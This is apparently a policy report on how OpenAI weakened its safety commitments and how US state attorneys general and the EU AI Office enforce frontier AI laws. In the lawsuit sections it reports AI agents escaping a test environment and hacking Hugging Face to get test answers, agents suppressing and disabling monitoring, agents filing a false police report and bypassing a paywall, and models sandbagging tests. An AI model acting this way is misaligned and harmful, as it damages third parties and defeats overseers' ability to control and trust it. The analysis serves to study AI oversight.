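Some critics also thought that the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development". Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported that OpenAI did not answer specific questions about this. One definition of Critical requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models had met the threshold but conceded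 that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. The alternative definition, which requires a "novel" attack strategy against "hardened" targets, is also vague.

Even OpenAI's promise to halt is ambiguous. The halt lasts until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and a company can specify a safeguard without building it. But elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, which implies that they must exist and work.

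On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that designation on September 1. Between those dates, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's latest models. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, though some work on Astra continued under stricter security. This looks like a serious response, but an official would struggle to say whether it was the halt that OpenAI had promised.

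### How OpenAI changed its legal commitments

OpenAI had said it would make its meaning explicit in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. On May 28, 2026, it published a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as its framework under SB 53. The new document does not contain the disputed clause. Its two higher cybersecurity tiers closely follow the old definitions of High and Critical, but OpenAI did not attach specific safeguards to them. OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures and commits not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, but it does not promise to halt development at the top tier.

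In the new document, OpenAI commits to assess the framework at least once a year, record why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and encrypt model weights. An auditor could check all three. The framework is much less firm about which safeguard a dangerous capability should trigger than about procedure.

OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. In practice, OpenAI was accused in February of breaking a specific promise, and by June it had a legal framework that did not include that promise. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated in late September that the company was still "working on a framework" to codify its newer training practices.

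### Does making promises binding weaken them?

SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking its promises but not for promising little. Suppose two developers skip the same biological-weapons tests. One had promised to run them before every release, and the other had promised to test "as appropriate". Only the first is clearly in breach. A careful lawyer would advise both to use the vaguer wording next time, although this would not make their models any safer.

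Gallagher makes this argument for the Midas Project in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Her main example is Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Policy once committed it to add specific safeguards at each level of capability or else pause. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied with the framework, because it was so easy to comply with.

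With OpenAI's new framework, at least two leading developers now have both a detailed voluntary policy and a vaguer legal one, as the argument predicts. This is good evidence that the law affects which promises companies put in their legal documents. However, Gallagher's group campaigns for stricter rules, and other readers might judge Anthropic's document less harshly.

There is less evidence that the law made companies abandon promises. Anthropic dropped its central commitment to pause from its *voluntary* policy in February 2026, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, blamed competitors who were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. A $1 million fine would add to that pressure,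 but the commercial cost of a pause was already far larger.

OpenAI had also revised its promises before California enacted SB 53. In April 2025, it stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company would handle persuasion risk outside the framework. The company also made long-range autonomy a "research category", an area without a fixed threshold of its own. It is hard to call the revision a simple retreat, because it also added new subjects, such as models that deliberately underperform on tests, and tied the two remaining levels to specific commitments.

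Defenders of the state laws can reply that three provisions limit how far a company can weaken its promises. One is the list of required topics, which sets a minimum. Gallagher reports that xAI's first draft framework, in February 2025, was mostly placeholders, and a document like that would now breach SB 53. The minimum is still low, though New York's stricter wording sets it higher.

Companies must also publish their reasons for a material change, which gives customers and journalists a chance to object. But companies have 30 days to publish them, and even a poor reason satisfies the requirement. A developer could weaken a safeguard, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. Legislators could prevent this delay by requiring publication before a change takes effect, with an exception for urgent security fixes.

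The ban on misleading statements also covers voluntary policies. If a company told the public that it would halt development at a certain threshold while its executives secretly planned to continue, the attorney general could sue over the statement. A company that made the promise sincerely and later changed its mind would probably not be liable, provided it stopped advertising it.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy whom Gallagher cites, regards the laws' lack of detailed requirements as a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards. This is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but a weaker reason not to require companies to set out their commitments in a clear form. A law could let each company choose its own thresholds but require it to list, for each one, the safeguard it triggers, the deadline and the person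 who decides whether the model has crossed it.

Legislators could also require officials and courts to read an unclear promise against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with insurance policies. That rule would have given OpenAI a strong reason to fix its clause before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. On its own, the rule might encourage companies to promise even less, so legislators would need to pair it with the requirements about form.

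### Fixed rules and broad standards

A *rule* specifies in advance what a company must do, such as report within 72 hours. A *standard* sets a more general goal, such as "adequate" cybersecurity, and leaves an official or judge to decide afterward whether the company met it. Rules are cheaper to enforce and easier to plan for, but they go out of date, and companies can satisfy them without serving their purpose. Standards can cover dangers that nobody foresaw, but every case takes longer to argue.

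xAI's framework of August 2025 contained an unusually precise rule. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher. Anyone could compare the two numbers. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding, so even this rule left a dispute about its scope. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49%. That may be a coincidence, but a company that knows the exact limit can aim just below it.

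Google chose a standard, promising new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Few people would deny that this was a material increase. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model applied, then said that it had carried out additional ones. The standard was clear enough in this case, but outsiders could not check whether Google had met it.

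Lawmakers can set both a standard for how safe a model must be and fixed rules for the records companies keep. They can also have a separate body write the technical rules, rather than write them themselves or leave them to the companies, though no such body exists for frontier AI. Gallagher points to American accounting, where an expert nonprofit board writes the detailed standards and the SEC oversees the board. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for governments to set the outcomes they want and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

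Some of the companies' own procedures are already precise enough to serve as rules. In its August post on pacing, OpenAI described a monitoring system that should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. An auditor with the system's logs could check compliance in an afternoon. If OpenAI moved the procedure into its legal framework, the attorney general could enforce it.

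### Incidents that nobody has to report

A definition can be clear and still leave out serious events. Under the states' definition, a foreign intelligence service could steal a company's most dangerous model, and the company would have no duty to report it as long as nobody was hurt. The EU's Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines that depend on the type of harm. The table compares the two approaches, again using invented events.

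| Event | State laws | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | Report within 5 days |
| A model escapes control and causes a regional power cut costing $20 million, with no injuries | No report, unless deception brings it within the definition | Report within 2 days |
| A model escapes control and seriously injures one person | Report | Report within 15 days |
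| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, and no harm follows | Report only if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably no report |

The Code covers more kinds of harm, but the states better cover the last event, which may be the most useful warning. But the event counts only if it shows increased catastrophic risk, and the states leave that judgment largely to the company. A developer could reason that its model tricked a monitor only to finish a coding task faster, so the incident showed no such increase, and an official could not dispute this without first learning of the incident.

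Companies' internal systems cover more than the law does. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an incident response plan with a "broad scope", under which staff investigate possible safety incidents and then decide whether the law requires a report. The company will therefore have records of many events it decided not to report. People can reasonably disagree about such decisions, including whether California's definition covered the Hugging Face break-in.

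A better definition would list events that a company must report whether or not they cause harm, such as theft of model weights, an agent's escape from its test environment, and unauthorized access to another organization's computers. Less serious events could go into the confidential summaries of internal risk that large developers must already send to California, and will later have to send to New York and Illinois. Those summaries could include a count of all internal safety incidents and a one-line reason for each decision not to report. Large developers are few enough that one official could read every line and ask for the full file when a reason seemed inadequate.

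## Why state attorneys general bring cases

Only an attorney general can seek the main penalties under the three state frontier laws, and none of those laws requires one to act. Attorneys general handle everything from rent fraud to opioid marketing and can bring only a fraction of the cases open to them, so they have to weigh a breach of a safety framework against other uses of their lawyers' time. By mid-November 2026, at least ten states had sued OpenAI over the safety of its models. Nine of them had no frontier AI law to use, and California, which had one, led with two much older laws.

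### The incentives of an elected prosecutor

Voters in 43 states elect their attorney general, and many attorneys general later run for higher office. In California, Jerry Brown went on to be governor and Kamala Harris became a US senator. McCubbins and Schwartz assumed that members of Congress want credit from potential supporters, and attorneys general probably want it too. A case earns the most credit when voters already know about the problem and can see who caused it.

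California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a Democrat, announced his suit against OpenAI in his office's press release *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). He then promoted it in his weekly newsletter, writing that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). It would be hard to rouse readers with a case about a framework that covers weight security in two vague sentences.

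Election dates only partly explain these lawsuits. Eight states sued OpenAI together on October 14, three weeks before six of them elected an attorney general. But Bonta filed on November 16, 13 days after California's election and too late to win votes. He had announced his investigation and a subpoena during the campaign, which may have given him the publicity he wanted. Or he may have needed more time to prepare the case.

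Attorneys general rarely have to wait for a new law, because every state bans unfair or deceptive business practices in general terms. The *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI*, for example, reminds companies that the state's Unfair Competition Law applies to them and that the legislature deliberately worded it broadly.

Attorneys general can also share the work. Political scientist Paul Nolette's *Federalism on Trial* (2015) describes how they increasingly sued in groups from the 1980s onward and used settlements to impose what amounted to national regulation. The best-known example is the 1998 tobacco settlement, in which 46 states won about $206 billion over 25 years, along with limits on advertising. More recently, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*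 (Levy, 2026) presents that settlement as the background to the October suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) suggests that it "whetted the appetite" of the states, and finds that the eight October complaints share the same lawyers and large identical passages. A small state that could not afford to build such a case alone can join one for little more than the cost of adapting the text.

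Sharing work favors cases that many states can bring. Deceptive marketing is much the same legal claim in Idaho and Arkansas, so one set of lawyers can draft for both, but a breach of SB 53 is a violation only in California. In 2027, New York and Illinois will be able to bring cases under similarly worded laws. That will make three states, compared with the 42 whose attorneys general sued Meta in 2023.

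### From the break-in to the lawsuit

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. AI agents running on those models got out and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They gained access to five customer datasets, but nobody was hurt.

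Hugging Face was an unusually capable complainant. It detected the intrusion itself, reported it to the FBI and published a technical account. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days after it happened and announced its own role on July 21. A hospital or small business might never have found out who attacked it.

Fifteen Republican attorneys general, led by Iowa's, sent a letter dated August 3 to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They based their account of the facts on news reports and statements from OpenAI and Hugging Face, so they needed no technical investigators to write it. None of the 15 states has a frontier AI law, and the attorneys general instead cited consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of documents and warned that a court could punish it for destroying them. They also demanded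 that OpenAI protect any employee who reported wrongdoing.

Their boldest demand was that OpenAI stop all internal tests that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely. Developers use these tests to learn whether a model is dangerous, though the demand is understandable after an escape. The EU requires adversarial testing of the most powerful models, and the state framework laws assume that companies measure dangerous capabilities. An attorney general without technical advice could easily win an order that makes a company's models less safe. A better order would set conditions for the tests, such as physical separation from the internet and staff who can stop a run at any hour.

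Bonta had a closer relationship with OpenAI than the people who wrote the letter did. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), he said that a year and a half of investigation and negotiation had secured concessions, including a promise that OpenAI would prioritize safety. He had this leverage because a nonprofit controlled the company and his office supervises charitable assets. *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a Shopifreaks newsletter summary of Politico's reporting, says the binding agreement also required a committee to review the safety and security of each model. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company nine months later, Bonta had to defend his own judgment in making the agreement as well as protect the public.

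Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. On September 30, his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for documents or answers (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued 47 days after the subpoena and 118 days after OpenAI's announcement. The privacy group noyb waited years for the Irish authority's fines, but those were final decisions, and Bonta has only started his case.

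### What California alleges and how OpenAI replies

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its for-profit company as defendants. Attorney General Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, then tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies while assuring the public that it tested models under strict control.

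Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. More than 80 incidents are much better evidence of a continuing practice than the Hugging Face attack alone. If that attack were a single accident, OpenAI could argue that it had fixed the problem and that a judge had nothing left to order.

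Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and by refusing to give details of every incident it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) treats this accusation as one of the central points of the case.

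If OpenAI was uncooperative, as alleged, that may also help explain why Bonta sued so quickly. A California company that considers a subpoena too broad can refuse parts of it, and the attorney general then has to ask a judge to compel an answer. A lawsuit gives his lawyers more ways to get evidence, including questioning employees under oath. OpenAI denies being uncooperative, and it might reasonably have withheld some technical details that could help other attackers.

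OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It pointed to its technical report, an independent report and stronger safeguards, and said it had worked constructively with Bonta's office. In a fuller version of the statement, OpenAI also said it had notified the affected organizations (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

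OpenAI is right that the problem is wider. In the nonprofits' suit of November 12, Irreplaceable Education Fund et al. attribute two other incidents to Anthropic's models: a false report to the Philadelphia police and the bypassing of a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. But being one of several offenders is rarely a defense, and prosecutors with few staff often start with the case that has the best evidence. Bonta had said in September that he was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). The other developers now know that a California attorney general will sue over an escaped agent.

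### Two old laws that ask for less proof

California's Unfair Competition Law covers three kinds of business practice. An "unlawful" practice breaks some other law. An "unfair" one can be illegal even if no other law forbids it, although courts have struggled to agree on how to define unfairness. A "fraudulent" one is likely to deceive the public, and the state doesn't have to show that the company intended to deceive anyone or that a particular customer lost money. Bonta also doesn't have to pass the lost-money test that the nonprofits do, because it applies only to private plaintiffs.

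The nuisance claim depends on a right that many people share, such as safe drinking water or a clear road. Bonta argues that no one who uses a connected computer should have to pay to protect themselves from OpenAI's experiments. In California, cases against companies that sold hazardous products have depended on whether the company knew about the hazard. That may be why Bonta stresses that OpenAI acted "knowingly" and cites nearly a decade of its own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks.

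He also quotes current and former OpenAI employees warning of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control. In a nuisance case, even a general warning like this helps show that the danger was serious and that the company had heard about it.

The table compares these laws with SB 53.

| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state must prove | The company broke a listed duty, such as following its framework | A business practice was unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive | The company substantially and unreasonably interfered with a right that many people share |
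| Officials who can sue | Attorney general only | Attorney general, district attorneys and some city attorneys | Attorney general, district attorneys and some other local officials |
| Money | Up to $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation by each defendant, plus restitution and profits from the practice | The cost of removing the danger |
| Court orders | The penalty section provides for none | An order to stop the practice | An order to remove the danger |

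The difference in the last row is probably the best reason to prefer the older laws. A penalty under SB 53 would not change OpenAI's test environment, but a judge in the present case could order the company to isolate dangerous tests and let outsiders check that it has. Given OpenAI's size, such an order could cost it far more than the penalties, and it would do more for safety.

The penalties are harder to compare because they depend on how a court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of two defendants, the maximum would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for one violation. But a court can also count misleading statements by how many people received them. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than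 240,000 violations. At the same rate, misleading 100,000 customers once would cost $125 million. OpenAI would argue that few customers chose ChatGPT because of what the company had said about internal test environments.

A state could also lose under either law. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought the state had stretched nuisance law too far. California's courts have been more receptive, but slow. In 2000, local governments there sued paint companies over lead in houses, and the case ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement. A ruling on OpenAI's 2026 test environment would be of little use if it took 19 years, so Bonta may care most about an early temporary order or a settlement.

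OpenAI could also argue, as the companies can in the nonprofits' suit, that a judge should not go further than SB 53 does. California's supreme court held in 1999 that the Unfair Competition Law can't punish conduct that another law expressly permits, but that a law does not permit conduct merely by failing to prohibit it. SB 53 does not authorize anyone to let agents loose on the internet, and it states that its duties add to those in other laws. The argument looks unlikely to defeat the whole case, though it might persuade a judge to issue a narrower order.

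### Is SB 53 part of the case?

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code section 17200 et seq.) and Civil Code section 3494, which lets public officials act against a nuisance. The caption does not cite SB 53, and neither do Bonta's opening allegations or the main news accounts of the suit.

Bonta's lawyers could still be relying on SB 53 within the unfair competition claim without naming it in the caption, since an "unlawful" practice can be a breach of any other statute. But there is some evidence that they would have mentioned it earlier if they were. In *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*, the California Attorney General's Office's case about computer code for 3D-printed guns, Bonta named the specific gun statutes in the first paragraph, next to the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 therefore seems to have at most a supporting role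 in the case against OpenAI.

Bonta's accusations resemble two duties under SB 53, which require a company to follow its own framework and to make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The first would have been difficult to use because, by July, OpenAI had replaced its Preparedness Framework, for the purposes of SB 53, with a document in which it promised "appropriate" measures. Bonta would have had to prove that OpenAI's test environment was not appropriate under the company's flexible standard, and could have won at most $1 million per violation. Under the older laws, he can argue that the environment was dangerous regardless of what was in the framework.

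The ban on misleading statements fits better, but it covers only catastrophic risk. Bonta can also use the Unfair Competition Law to challenge OpenAI's claims about ordinary security.

The older law also lets other officials sue if a future attorney general is less interested in AI. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, joined Bonta in the gun case and could bring an unfair competition suit of his own against a company based in his city. SB 53 blocks cities and counties from writing their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but city attorneys can still sue under the older law. Legislators in New York and Illinois could create a similar backup by letting a second official sue when the attorney general declines.

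### Whether OpenAI had to report the attack

KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported in July that California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Three parts of the law's definition of a critical safety incident clearly don't apply, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was far from catastrophic.

The fourth part, on models that deceive their own developer, is less clear. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so the exclusion may not cover the escape. But the state would still need evidence that agents deceived the company, not just that nobody was watching them. It would also have to show that the deception revealed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

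A later incident seems to fit the definition more easily. Boone reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This happened during ordinary work, so no exclusion for tests would apply. OpenAI could still argue that catastrophic risk had not increased.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI filed a report on either event, but such reports are confidential, so it may have done so. Bonta may not know whether it did, since the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to pass reports on to him. California should require the office to forward every report to him within a day. Otherwise the official who can sue may learn about a serious incident from the newspapers, as 15 of his colleagues did.

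### Florida and the eight states

Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI on June 1, before the Hugging Face attack. He had been appointed in 2025 and would have to win election in November to keep the office. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT aided mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and made children addicted. Uthmeier is suing Altman personally as well as the company.

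Uthmeier's complaint has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Much of the evidence in its opening pages came from OpenAI's advertisements, news reports and published research. Uthmeier compares examples of false or dangerous answers with marketing that presented ChatGPT as safe for families and useful for health care, and his lawyers didn't need access to a test environment to do so. They also stated that they were making no federal claims, which should help them keep the case in Florida state court.

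The eight states that sued in October followed a similar plan. The table compares the three sets of cases.

| | Florida, June 1 | Eight states, October 14 | California, November 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party of the attorneys general | Republican | Seven Republicans, one Democrat | Democrat |
| Who was harmed | ChatGPT users, including children | ChatGPT users, including children | Hugging Face, and a public at risk of further attacks |
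| Main claims | Deceptive practices, negligence, defective product, nuisance | Consumer protection | Unfair competition, nuisance |
| Orders sought | Stop the practices and remove the nuisance | Change ChatGPT; some seek limits on self-improving models | Stop the practices and remove the nuisance |

An attorney general's party affects which cases they choose more than how willing they are to sue. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes the "partisan cast" of the October group, in which only Arizona had a Democratic attorney general. But Republicans were also the first to write to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. A developer can't expect a change of party in one state to end this kind of enforcement.

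Six of the eight states that sued in October had signed the August letter and promised "decisive action" over the attack, but their suits mainly concern harm to ChatGPT users. A case about children and grieving parents is more familiar than one about a damaged test environment, and the states had just used a similar one against Meta. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some of the suits also ask courts to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models share human values. States can therefore raise frontier safety in a consumer case, although a judge who accepts that ChatGPT misled teenagers may not see why the remedy should cover OpenAI's research.

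### Visible harm and paperwork

These cases and some inaction support the common view that attorneys general act on visible harm and ignore paperwork. Bonta's office has announced no case over the Midas Project's February allegation about OpenAI's framework. Since January 2026, California has also required developers to publish summaries of their training data, but Sokhansanj noted in a commentary on xAI's lawsuit to block the rule that the state had not yet enforced it.

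But visible harm does not always lead an attorney general to sue. In 2025, parents sued OpenAI over a teenager's suicide, which they blamed on ChatGPT. Bonta met Altman and other company leaders and was "encouraged" by their response, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). The theft of some test answers did lead him to sue. One difference is that Bonta thought OpenAI was cooperating in the first case and later accused it of stonewalling in the second. His move from a meeting to a lawsuit follows the escalation in Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid.

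The Hugging Face attack did less direct damage than many ordinary data breaches. It attracted attention because it was public, easy to understand, and seemed to warn of something worse. Attorneys general may therefore respond to frightening incidents even when the injuries are small, which would help the enforcement of laws meant to prevent catastrophes.

Attorneys general sometimes bring cases over paperwork too. In 2022, California Attorney General Rob Bonta settled with the cosmetics retailer Sephora for $1.2 million, after his office checked online retailers' compliance with the state's privacy law. Sephora had not told customers that it was selling their data and had ignored automatic opt-out signals. Nobody had suffered an obvious injury, but the duty was specific and an investigator could test compliance with a web browser.

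In 2024, for example, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton settled with Pieces Technologies, whose AI software summarized patients' records for hospitals. The company had advertised an error rate of less than one in 100,000, which Paxton said was probably inaccurate. He alleged no injury to any patient and collected no fine, but the company agreed to disclose more about its products' accuracy and risks. A false claim about a frontier model's safety tests would be a similar case.

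An attorney general enforces disclosure duties when consumers read the disclosure and the office's staff can easily check it. A missing safety framework or transparency report meets the second condition, and a warning letter would probably be enough to get it published. A false safety claim in an advertisement could meet both conditions. Confidential summaries of internal risk meet neither, since consumers don't see them and the attorney general may not receive them. Skipped tests also meet neither, unless someone leaks the records or an incident reveals the omission.

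This prediction rests on little experience with frontier AI laws. California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and it is the only one of the three that anybody could have used against OpenAI in 2026. A single SB 53 case over a late report or a skipped test would be strong evidence that the state's attorney general is willing to pursue violations that have drawn little publicity.

### California's new AI staff

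To bring such a case, Bonta would need people who can read a developer's logs. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that he plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws. The Criterion AI describes the program as an AI accountability unit and reports that legislators were considering a bill to require one. The unit's size and budget remain unclear. The complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers besides Bonta, any of whom could spend most of the next few years on the case.

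Even two or three good engineers would help. They could assess whether OpenAI's answers to a subpoena leave out something important, and tell a judge which restrictions on testing would be workable. They could also spend part of each year checking frameworks and reports that haven't been in the news. Bonta's office said in October that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more broadly, but staff hired to monitor an industry can easily end up working on its biggest lawsuit.

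Legislators could protect some of that time. New York and Illinois already charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, and California could use a similar fee to pay for technologists who work only on frontier AI. The legislature could also require the attorney general to respond when an auditor or the Office of Emergency Services refers a suspected breach. The attorney general would have 90 days to open a case or give legislators a confidential written explanation for declining. An elected attorney general could still ignore a skipped safety test, but might have to defend the written reason after an accident.

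## How the EU's AI Office decides when to act

Officials in the AI Office do not run for election, and neither do the members of the European Commission who oversee it. National governments nominate the commissioners, and the European Parliament approves them as a group for a five-year term. The Office therefore lacks the electoral motive that draws US state attorneys general to visible cases, and its decisions to act depend more on its mandate, budget, reputation and relations with Washington.

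### An appointed regulator's incentives

The AI Office works only on AI, so it would have little to show if it never enforced the AI Act, whereas an attorney general who ignores AI can point to victories over landlords and drug companies. This makes some action by the office likely, though it could be a letter rather than a fine.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the US drug regulator, that agencies protect their standing with several audiences at once. The AI Office has to look competent to engineers, firm to the European Parliament and fair to judges. Losing in court can badly damage that standing. In 2009, the Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion for abusing its market power, and in 2022 an EU court annulled the fine because the economic analysis was flawed. Officials who remember that case will want extensive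 evidence before accusing a company such as OpenAI of breaking the rules.

The largest difference between the AI Office and a state prosecutor is diplomatic pressure. The commissioners who jointly decide on major fines also negotiate the EU's trade with the United States, where most frontier developers are based. In December 2025, 18 days after the Commission fined the social network X, the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law behind the fine. Large antitrust fines have also annoyed President Trump, according to McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. Trump has called existential risk from AI a "hoax", according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

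This pressure probably affects the timing and size of fines more than whether the AI Office asks questions, since a confidential letter gives Washington little to retaliate against. The pressure can also ease. Brussels saw a better chance of a global AI agreement after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, according to a Financial Times report cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

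Members of the European Parliament press for stronger enforcement. Axel Voss, a German member and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, objected that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from "a company blog post". Commission officials, however, told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of their incidents before the public heard, according to a wire report carried by Euronext. Even if the officials are right, Benifei's complaint shows that the Office can suffer politically for looking passive.

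### Four powers, in order

The Act gives the Commission several powers over providers of general-purpose models, and the AI Office exercises them.

| Power | What the Commission can do | When it can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | When it needs them to assess compliance |
| Evaluations (Article 92) | Test a model or appoint experts to do so, with access to the model and its source code | When the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
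| Measures (Article 93) | Require a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | When necessary; an order to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| Fines (Article 101) | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | After finding an intentional or negligent breach |

The Commission can skip enforcement steps. For example, if a provider's own documents prove that it never assessed a serious risk, the Commission could fine it without testing the model. But most cases will begin with an *information request*, a formal demand for documents or answers, because officials need to know what happened inside the company before they can choose the next step.

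Evaluations take much more work. One reason to start an evaluation is an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the Office. Before August 2026, the Commission could see a company's strongest models only if the company agreed. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that OpenAI approached the Commission, while cooperation with Anthropic was harder to arrange. A provider that refuses access now risks a fine.

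The Office still seems to be working out how to run these tests. It has asked for expert advice on "embedded" evaluations (European Commission, *Call for participants*) and held a workshop on who is qualified to do them (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*). None of the news reports on its first four months mentions a compulsory evaluation.

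Companies can also settle under Article 93. Before requiring anything, the Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Lawfare compares this to EU competition law, in which companies often promise to change their behavior without the Commission finding that they broke the law.

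For a developer whose agents had escaped, useful commitments might include running dangerous tests on machines with no physical connection to the internet, logging every run, and letting an outside expert inspect the logs twice a year. A settlement would be much faster than a contested fine and easier to defend in Washington. But other developers would not learn whether the original conduct was illegal, so a quiet settlement would lose much of the deterrent effect that the paper-mill fines had on others.

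Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring a measure that the Commission requested under Article 93, but it does not separately list breaking a binding commitment as grounds for a fine. The Commission can reduce the risk of a dispute by wording each commitment as a way of meeting a specific duty in Article 55, so that breaking the commitment also breaches that duty.

### Why a false answer is easier to punish than an unsafe model

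To fine a company for an unsafe model, the Commission must show that the model posed a systemic risk, that the company's precautions fell short of what the Act requires, and that the company was at least negligent. Experts can disagree about each point. To fine a company for refusing to answer a request, the Commission need only show that it set a deadline and received no answer by then. If the company gave a misleading answer, the Commission needs that answer and a document that contradicts it.

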